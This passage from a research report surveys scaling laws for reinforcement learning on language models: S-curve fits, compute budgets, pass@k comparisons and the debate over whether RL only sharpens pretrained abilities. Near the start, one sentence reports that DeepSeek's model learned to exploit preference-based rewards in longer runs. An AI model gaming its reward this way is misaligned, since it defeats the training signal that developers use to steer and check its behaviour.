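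| R1 Dev1 | fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL, mainly for reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL with correctness and preference rewards | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RL mostly improved what the reward measured. R1's first RL stage added 15 points on AIME but about 6 on AlpacaEval, which tests how often a judge prefers a model's answers. The last stage included rewards from models of human preference, and it added 25 points on AlpacaEval and fewer than 2 on AIME.

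DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the final 400 steps, because in longer runs the model learned to exploit them. DeepSeek also did little RL on software engineering, because the tests take so long to run, and R1 was not much better at those tasks than DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. More RL compute helps only where answers can be checked reliably and fast enough to repeat the check millions of times.

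### A curve for reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* shows that RL can raise scores a lot, but a few successful runs can't establish how performance depends on compute. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, set out to measure this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in October 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

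Most of the runs used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team had first fine-tuned on examples of long reasoning. It then practised on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, minus 1,000 that the team held back for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of the held-out problems 16 times. Khatri and colleagues plotted the average share of correct answers against the GPU-hours used so far and fitted this S-curve:

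R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the score after C GPU-hours of RL. R0 is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

Suppose that R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, Cmid/C is 1, so the score is 0.2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40. Now suppose that a second recipe learns more slowly but has a higher ceiling, with A = 0.7 and Cmid = 4,000:

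| GPU-hours | Score with the first recipe (invented) | Score with the second recipe (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A developer who compared the two at 1,000 GPU-hours would pick the first and end up with a worse model after a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases in which the method that did better early on did worse later. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they warn that longer training can't fix a recipe with a low ceiling. Developers can use the curve to spot such a recipe before the full run.

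Their main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL, though on newer chips. They fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. They left out the earlier scores because these rise abruptly before settling into the S-shape. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores from the second half of the run fell close to the predicted curve. The method also worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

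The choice of an S-curve affected the predicted ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same part of the 100,000-hour run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the points below 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's prediction fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%. Far above Cmid the two formulas are nearly identical, so a power law fitted only to late data gives the right ceiling, but most of the money has been spent by the time those data are available.

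However, the forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. On the fitted curve (B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. The next 50,000 took it to 98%, which raised the score by at most about three percentage points. In the shorter experiments, which fitted the curve up to 8,000 GPU-hours and ran to 16,000, the standard recipe had also made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. These tests show that the curve can predict a plateau once the score is close to it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could do so while the score was still climbing steeply.

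### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested design choices one at a time and sorted them by whether they changed the ceiling, A, or only how fast the model approached it. One of the two changes that raised the ceiling substantially was to the rule for updating the weights. GRPO limits how far a token's probability may move, which makes some tokens drop out of an update, whereas CISPO, a rule from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps every token in the update and caps its influence.

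The other was numerical precision. A large RL system uses one set of software to generate answers quickly and another to update the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small mismatches affect the update. Using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

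Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the algorithm averages over answers, how it normalises the advantages, and PipelineRL, a system that sends new weights to the chips writing answers without waiting for them to finish. The team combined the best options into a recipe, ScaleRL, and then varied its scale:

| Run | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
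| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens, from 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 answers per update, from 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches made the model learn more slowly at first but raised the ceiling by 3.5 points. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the paper treats differences below 0.02 as noise. The larger model had the highest ceiling by far and passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

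A design choice that raises the ceiling in one recipe may mostly affect speed in another. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished ScaleRL recipe and reversed its choices one at a time, every version reached about the same ceiling. That included the versions that went back to the older update rule or the lower precision, even though replacing these had looked most important when the starting point was a basic recipe. In the finished recipe, the two changes mostly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues kept them because they made training more stable, and the precision fix still helped on the larger model. So A depends on the whole combination of choices, and a developer can't assume that a change worth nine points in one set-up will be worth nine in another.

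The curve also applies only to runs that stay stable. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were being cut off at the length limit. An S-curve fitted to the early part of that run would not have predicted the instability.

### Competing curves

Khatri and colleagues worked with two models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at how model size affects learning. They used GRPO to train models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong, and fitted a power law for each model size N:

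log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the rate of learning. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the share of wrong answers by about a fifth. Larger models learned faster, but k approaches a limit, Kmax, and rose little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one for the same total compute, because each of its training steps used less compute. A fit to the smaller models predicted the largest model's k well. The same formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though they scored lower.

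Tan and colleagues also found that a developer can reuse problems, which is useful because good checkable problems are scarce. With the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused the model to overfit. The gains hardly spread beyond mathematics. Scores in coding and science rose only slightly, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

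Taken literally, Tan and colleagues' formula implies that enough compute would bring the share of wrong answers arbitrarily close to zero, whereas the ScaleRL curve levels off at 61% or 65% correct. Both formulas can fit well because Tan and colleagues' data mostly cover the period of rapid improvement, where the curves look similar.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding. They then fitted an S-curve and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run flattened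 out as expected from the S-curve. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less so for coding and planning.

They also offer an explanation of why both curves fit. In their simplified model, an AI system first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL shifts probability towards the strategies that work. The S-curve and the straight line both approximate this model over a limited stretch of training, with an error below 1% as long as the probability of picking a working strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. If that is right, either law should fit closely over a short range, so a close fit gives little reason to prefer one forecast to the other.

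Meta's own charts in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) show accuracy on the training problems rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rises smoothly. This is evidence that RL gains can be regular in a large commercial model, but a straight line over the range of one run doesn't rule out a ceiling at higher step counts.

### Dividing an RL budget

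Hoffmann and colleagues' law for pretraining was useful largely because it told developers how to split their compute between model size and data. An RL budget has more parts, and several groups have looked for a similar rule. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute as the number of answers that a model writes during training:

C = problems per update × answers per problem × number of updates

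With a budget of a million answers and 32 problems per update, a developer could make about 3,900 updates with 8 answers per problem, or 61 updates with 512 answers per problem. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models, the best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then leveled off. Models trained with fewer answers per problem improved quickly and then stalled, while those trained with more improved slowly at first but kept improving for longer. The number of problems per update mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

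On problems that the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size (the number of answers sampled per problem) rose as high as 512, and 2,048 brought no further benefit. Larger groups mainly made the model more consistent. On problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time, larger groups helped it find rare successes, as the arithmetic of GRPO would suggest. But the best size levelled off sooner, because many of the answers in very large groups went to problems that the model never solved, and it learned nothing from those.

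A large group also reduces interference, in which learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easier set, the model almost never solved some problems by the end that it could often solve at the start, and this happened less with larger groups.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of answers per problem made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total number of answers per update fixed. The best number also depends on the problem set. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number of answers per problem fell from 512 to 256, and larger numbers led to overfitting.

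Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, account for compute more fully by dividing a fixed budget, in FLOP, among writing answers, updating the weights and scoring the answers. Scoring takes almost no compute when a program checks the final answer, but a lot when a second language model rates each step of the reasoning. In their experiments on a model with 3 billion parameters, the reward was highest when updates took about 72% of the compute under most program-based rewards, and about 44% when a separate model did the scoring.

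The best split also depended on the test. Accuracy on final answers was usually higher with more updates, while scores from a judge of reasoning quality were highest at a middle setting. The differences in accuracy are too small to be strong evidence. Across the reward systems, the best scores ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, with an error from chance alone of about two points. Wilhelm and Kao used one model family and only two answers per problem, and they say they are not proposing a general law.

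Other kinds of RL may follow simpler rules. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language modelling, finds that the best model size and batch size follow power laws in training compute. For language models, the best allocation seems to depend so much on the starting model and the problems that developers still have to run their own small experiments.

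### Compared with pretraining laws

In Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025), Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI welcomes Khatri and colleagues' work as the first definitive paper on scaling RL, but considers its curves a long way from pretraining laws. He argues that they have different uses. A pretraining law helps a developer choose model size and the amount of data before one enormous run, which is too expensive to rehearse. With RL, a developer can start several runs, see how their curves bend and continue the best one. Models often make about 80% of their gain early in training, so the forecast mostly covers the last few points. Lambert adds that pretraining laws might have looked just as limited early on.

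The evidence for RL scaling covers a narrower range of compute than the evidence for pretraining. From 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours is a factor of 67, less than two orders of magnitude, and only one run went that far. Kaplan and colleagues' loss law held over several orders of magnitude. RL curves also describe a score that can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off, though it isn't yet known where.

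Another weakness is that Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Pretraining researchers do much the same when they measure loss on held-out text, but a sample of the web covers far more than 53,000 mathematics problems do. In the main runs, scores on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, also rose with RL compute. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside tests stagnated while the score on the held-out problems kept improving, so a rising curve does not guarantee improvement on other problems.

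The paper says it does not try to characterise how well the gains generalise. It tests one combination of mathematics and code, in which each subject followed its own curve, and leaves tasks that require many actions to future work. Lambert points out that it also uses a single mathematics dataset, which he considers fairly easy for current methods, and gives no guidance on choosing a base model.

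For forecasting, the biggest gap in RL scaling laws is the effect of the base model. R0, A, B and Cmid must be refitted for each new model and recipe, and no published formula predicts them from pretraining compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes that post-training laws take the starting model as given, just as pretraining laws take later use as given. Khatri and colleagues call a law combining pretraining compute, model size and RL data the natural next step. Until someone finds one, a developer can use an RL curve to estimate how a run already under way will end, but an outsider can't use it to predict next year's models.

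A fitted ceiling also doesn't show how far RL can go. In these experiments, changing the numerical precision, allowing longer answers and using a larger model each raised the ceiling.

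## The view that post-training only brings out what pretraining put in

Some researchers think reinforcement learning can never take a pretrained model far beyond what it could already do. On this view, a model gets all its ways of reasoning from pretraining, and later training makes it use the successful ones more often. Pretraining compute would then remain the right basis for a forecast, because it would set the limit on a model's capabilities, and post-training would affect only how close the model gets to that limit.

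Aschenbrenner also argued that a base model can do more than it shows, and he expected large gains from bringing out those abilities. If pretraining limits what post-training can achieve, each improvement in post-training leaves less room for later ones, and only a better base model can raise the limit.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can't show whether post-training adds new abilities, because a model that fails a problem once might solve it on the fiftieth attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models by pass@k, which counts a model as able to solve a problem if at least one of k attempts succeeds. They used k as high as 1,024. The paper was a best paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, and later papers on the question usually start from its result.

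The main comparison used three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions of them that another group had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

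Yue and colleagues also followed the change during a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
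| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end, the model was far more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts. This suggests sharpening, meaning that training makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11% to 45%, but the base model would almost certainly solve both problems within 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model would solve only A.

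Results for individual problems fit this explanation. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. On about fifty programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved all but one of those 20.

Some of the decline in the table may come from overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the model was mostly learning the training problems while its coverage shrank. Yue and colleagues also tried six RL algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), but scores this close to 100% are weak evidence of whether RL expands or reduces coverage.

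A correct final answer can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64% of them right within 1,024 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. Five of the six clear AIME cases included at least one valid solution. But one of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, and the final answer is correct because the two errors cancel. The programming results are better evidence, because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

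The pattern also applies only to RL. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions written by the much larger R1, a process called distillation. It stayed well ahead of its base model at every k. So the view is false of post-training in general, because fine-tuning can give a model ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher. A forecaster who knows only the small model's pretraining compute would underestimate it, even if, as a defender of the view could reply, the teacher got those abilities from its own pretraining.

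Even if the ceiling is real, these models were far below it. The RL-trained models' pass@1 on new problems was more than 40 points lower than the base model's pass@256. Better post-training could therefore raise pass@1 a lot before reaching any limit set by pretraining.

### Why RL might not get past the base model

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong (see the previous section). If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and each group has eight answers, only about one group in 1,250 will contain a correct answer, so the model learns little from the problems it most needs to learn from.

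RL systems for games such as Go have improved far beyond their starting point, in some cases with no human examples. Yue and colleagues think language is different because the number of possible answers is much larger. A model that wrote tokens at random would never earn a reward, so RL needs a pretrained model to suggest plausible answers. That dependence also limits what RL can explore, because answers far from what the base model tends to write are usually nonsense, and training pushes the model away from them.

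RL training also makes a model's answers less varied, which can remove rare solutions that the base model had. Yue and colleagues tried to undo this by sampling from the RL-trained model with more randomness, until its next-token choices were as uncertain as the base model's. That helped a little, but the base model still solved more problems when both models had many attempts at each one. Drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly.

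This argument shows only that a model can't learn from a problem while all its attempts at it fail. Practice on other problems might still teach the model what it needs to solve that one.

### Getting the same gain without training

If RL only sharpens a base model, sampling differently from that model should give results similar to RL's. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

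A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, raises probabilities to the same power one token at a time, which can favour different answers. As an invented example, suppose a base model can begin the bakery problem in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and the second leads to three different solutions with probabilities of 20% each. Low-temperature sampling raises the probabilities of the beginnings, 40% and 60%, to the fourth power and so picks the second 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probabilities of complete solutions to the fourth power and picks the first beginning 84% of the time, because it leads to the most likely solution.

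No one can calculate the new probabilities directly, since that would mean adding up every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them with an old statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how much probability the model assigns to the old and new versions. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. Nothing in the process checks whether the answer is correct. On MATH500, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

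These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training on mathematics:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO without changing any weights. It also kept the variety of the base model's outputs, and it beat the RL-trained model when more than one attempt per problem was allowed. This is good evidence that much of the gain from a short RL run on problems like these comes from abilities the base model already had.

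However, two-thirds of the MATH500 gain came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. Ordinary sampling from a base model is a weak baseline, and some of the apparent benefit of RL in such comparisons comes only from correcting that weakness. Power sampling's largest win over RL is even weaker evidence. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO, but it had scored 21.3% before RL, so this GRPO run had made it worse at programming.

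Later work has made the method more practical. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the sharpened probabilities differ from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is unsure what to write next, so they concentrated the resampling there.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

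In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations of the RL gain on the same model and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and gave it the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated its answers and measured how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered.

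Power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but the base model scored about the same (13.3%) by always choosing its most likely next token. On AIME 2024 power sampling did no better than ordinary sampling. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, it did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on both exams. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain across three models.

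This result is evidence against the claim that RL only sharpens, although the sampler may be part of the reason for it. The share of responses that reached no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more of them ended in repetition. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's settings of 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but used a longer token limit, so each block was about 512 tokens instead of 192. The sampler therefore had fewer rewrites per token, and more might have helped.

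Their next test combined the two models. At every position, the program compared the base model's most likely next token with the RL-trained model's. If the two tokens matched, it sampled from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the RL-trained model's token. They differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the RL-trained model's token there recovered 90.5% of the gain.

| How the base model's answer was generated | pass@1 on AIME | Share of RL gain |
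|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 0% |
| Forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The RL-trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The RL-trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain from RL. This supports the view that RL brings out existing ability, since a single word can't teach a model any mathematics. But the 35% figure is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only about 17%, and the base model's score varied by around two points between runs.

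The 4% result supports both sides. The base model wrote 96% of each successful solution, including most of the calculation, so it could carry out the reasoning once something steered it. But the steering came from tokens that weren't the base model's top choice. When the program used the base model's top choice at the same positions, most of the benefit disappeared. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the answers, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, and 4% of 6,200 is about 250 tokens, which is a lot of steering.

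Simple rules couldn't reproduce those choices. The RL-trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks its work, but forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers at set points cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. The RL-trained model apparently learned when to change direction and what to write next.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the coverage test. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' results. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The combination also has to run both models at every step. Still, the result weakens the case for judging what RL taught a model from pass@k curves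 alone, because an RL-trained model can lose coverage overall and still have learned choices that help solve more problems.

### Practice on steps and practice at the boundary

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a way around the missing training signal. A model may never solve a long problem but often get each of its steps right. If it succeeds at each step 30% of the time, it will solve a five-step problem in 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of attempts. RL on the single steps has plenty of correct answers to learn from. If it raises the success rate per step to 70%, the rate for the whole problem rises to 0.7^5, or 17%. RL has only sharpened each step, but the model can now usually solve the whole problem within a few attempts.

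Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of algebra, to avoid problems the models could have seen in pretraining. One system combines three-letter codes by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z, so that A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Training made solvable 22.6% of the test problems that a model had previously failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of 60%. A model's success rate on a chain closely followed the product of its success rates on the separate steps.

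This is a direct counterexample to the idea that RL can't help with problems the model never solves during training. Its scope is narrow, because the tasks break cleanly into steps and most of the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had done well before.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged, carefully controlled RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. But in Yue and colleagues' run, coverage kept falling as training went on, so if *ProRL* is right, the controls must matter as much as the length of training.

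Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the unsolved problems directly. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its abilities. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ten just inside it and ten just outside, and they trained the first model on these solutions. Next, they trained it with GRPO on problems chosen to suit its new level. They repeated the cycle three times.

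Averaged over five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The averages hide large differences between the models, which are clear from their mean scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Model | pass@256 before | After ordinary RL | After curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
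| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

Ordinary RL lowered the Llama model's coverage by 15 points but raised Qwen3-8B's by 14, almost as much as the curriculum did. If the Qwen3-8B result is sound, ordinary RL can expand the set of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, contrary to the usual pattern.

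There is reason to doubt it, because the starting scores look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base over four years of AIME. The DeepSeek model, a distilled reasoning model, got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, which is hard to explain unless the test conditions lowered its score. Training may have taught these models to finish their answers or put them in the expected format, which would raise pass@256 without any new ability to reason.

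The result is also harder to interpret because the teacher's solutions could have introduced new methods, as distillation does, and the study included no run that used those solutions without RL. It is therefore stronger evidence that post-training can go beyond the base model than that RL can. The broader claim may be the one that matters to forecasters, since developers can combine RL with training on a teacher's solutions.

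### How pretraining changes the RL curve

Researchers can study what RL changes more closely in chess, because they can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained chess models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with RL.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, which plain sharpening would usually make rarer. But it strengthened wrong moves more often there than on easy puzzles. These opposing effects help explain why RL steadily raised pass@1 while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. The starting probabilities come from the fine-tuned models, so they don't show how likely the moves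 were straight after pretraining. A move below 5% can also still be quite common, since one with a 4% chance would almost certainly turn up within 128 samples.

For forecasting, the more useful result is a formula that joins the two stages:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, and f(L) is the score that a model with loss L reaches at C_ref. The function g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds, and it rises mainly with T. This is a small-scale version of the combined law that Khatri and colleagues called for, and it covers only the part of the RL curve where scores are still climbing.

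The rank correlation between pretraining loss and score rose from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. Pretraining loss can therefore remain an excellent predictor of the final score even if RL does more than sharpen abilities the model already had.

According to the same study's fitted law, the best share of compute to use for RL rises with total compute, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. But extra pretraining often improved pass@16 more than extra RL did. A forecaster would therefore need to track both pretraining and RL compute to predict what a model can do reliably, but could rely more on pretraining compute to predict what it can do given many attempts.

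### What "already present" means

Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so with enough samples it would eventually produce almost any answer. Even picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a particular 200-token answer about once in 10^895 attempts. The claim that a solution was "already present" in the base model is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of samples.

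Yue and colleagues argue on their project website that RL might find a solution over millions of samples if the base model has a one in 10,000 or 100,000 chance of solving the problem, but almost certainly won't if the chance is one in ten billion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, so a solution that rare would probably never have appeared, even if every attempt had been at the same problem.

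A conclusion can also reverse when the limit on attempts changes. Another group reported that its RL-trained model had solved four AIME problems that its starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts, and it solved three of the four within 1,024 and the last after 5,120. In Wang and colleagues' five-step example, a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, but a 92% chance within 1,024. So the model would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test for having the ability but pass Yue and colleagues'.

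With longer chains, the choice of test stops mattering. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in 30 billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic number of samples to include a success. Raising the rate to 90% per step would let it solve the problem in 12% of attempts. In practice this would be a new ability, though someone could still describe it as sharpening, since the model could already do every step.

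The relevant number of attempts also depends on how the model is used. A thousand attempts may be practical when a program can check which answer is correct. Without a way to identify the correct answer, having one among a thousand wrong ones is almost useless, and a rise in pass@1 is a real gain in what the model can do.

A decisive experiment would use problems written after the models' training data ends, with answers that are hard to guess and easy to check, such as programs with thorough tests. Researchers would give the base model at least as many attempts as the RL run generates, and use the same prompts and token limits for the base and RL-trained models. If RL made the model reliable on problems that the base model never solved, it would have done more than amplify solutions that sampling the base model could find. Repeating this with base models of different pretraining compute,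 each with several amounts of RL, would show forecasters whether more RL can make up for a weaker base model or whether each base model levels off at its own limit.

The existing results are a limited guide to frontier models. Yue and colleagues saw the pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to the smallest models. But these groups' own RL runs were short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Yue and colleagues for 450, and Zhang and colleagues' best version came from step 460, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Most of the problems also required a single written answer, and Yue and colleagues suggest that training a model to act over many turns, with feedback along the way, might take it beyond what the base model can do.

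They also don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the outcome. According to their website, they were comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero. Both have 671 billion parameters, so that comparison would test the view at large scale much better than any of the experiments on small models.

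## The view that recent gains come mainly from longer thinking and will slow

Reinforcement learning improves a language model's answers of a given length and also teaches the model to make good use of much longer ones. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that most of the gain comes from the longer answers. These are expensive because the model has to generate a long chain of thought every time it answers.

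Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, concludes that progress from extra compute will soon slow. Developers could multiply their RL compute many times over while it was tiny compared with pretraining compute, but it no longer is. On this view, the pretraining scaling laws missed a real source of progress, but a forecaster who assumes that progress will continue at the same rate will overestimate future gains.

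### The two o1 charts

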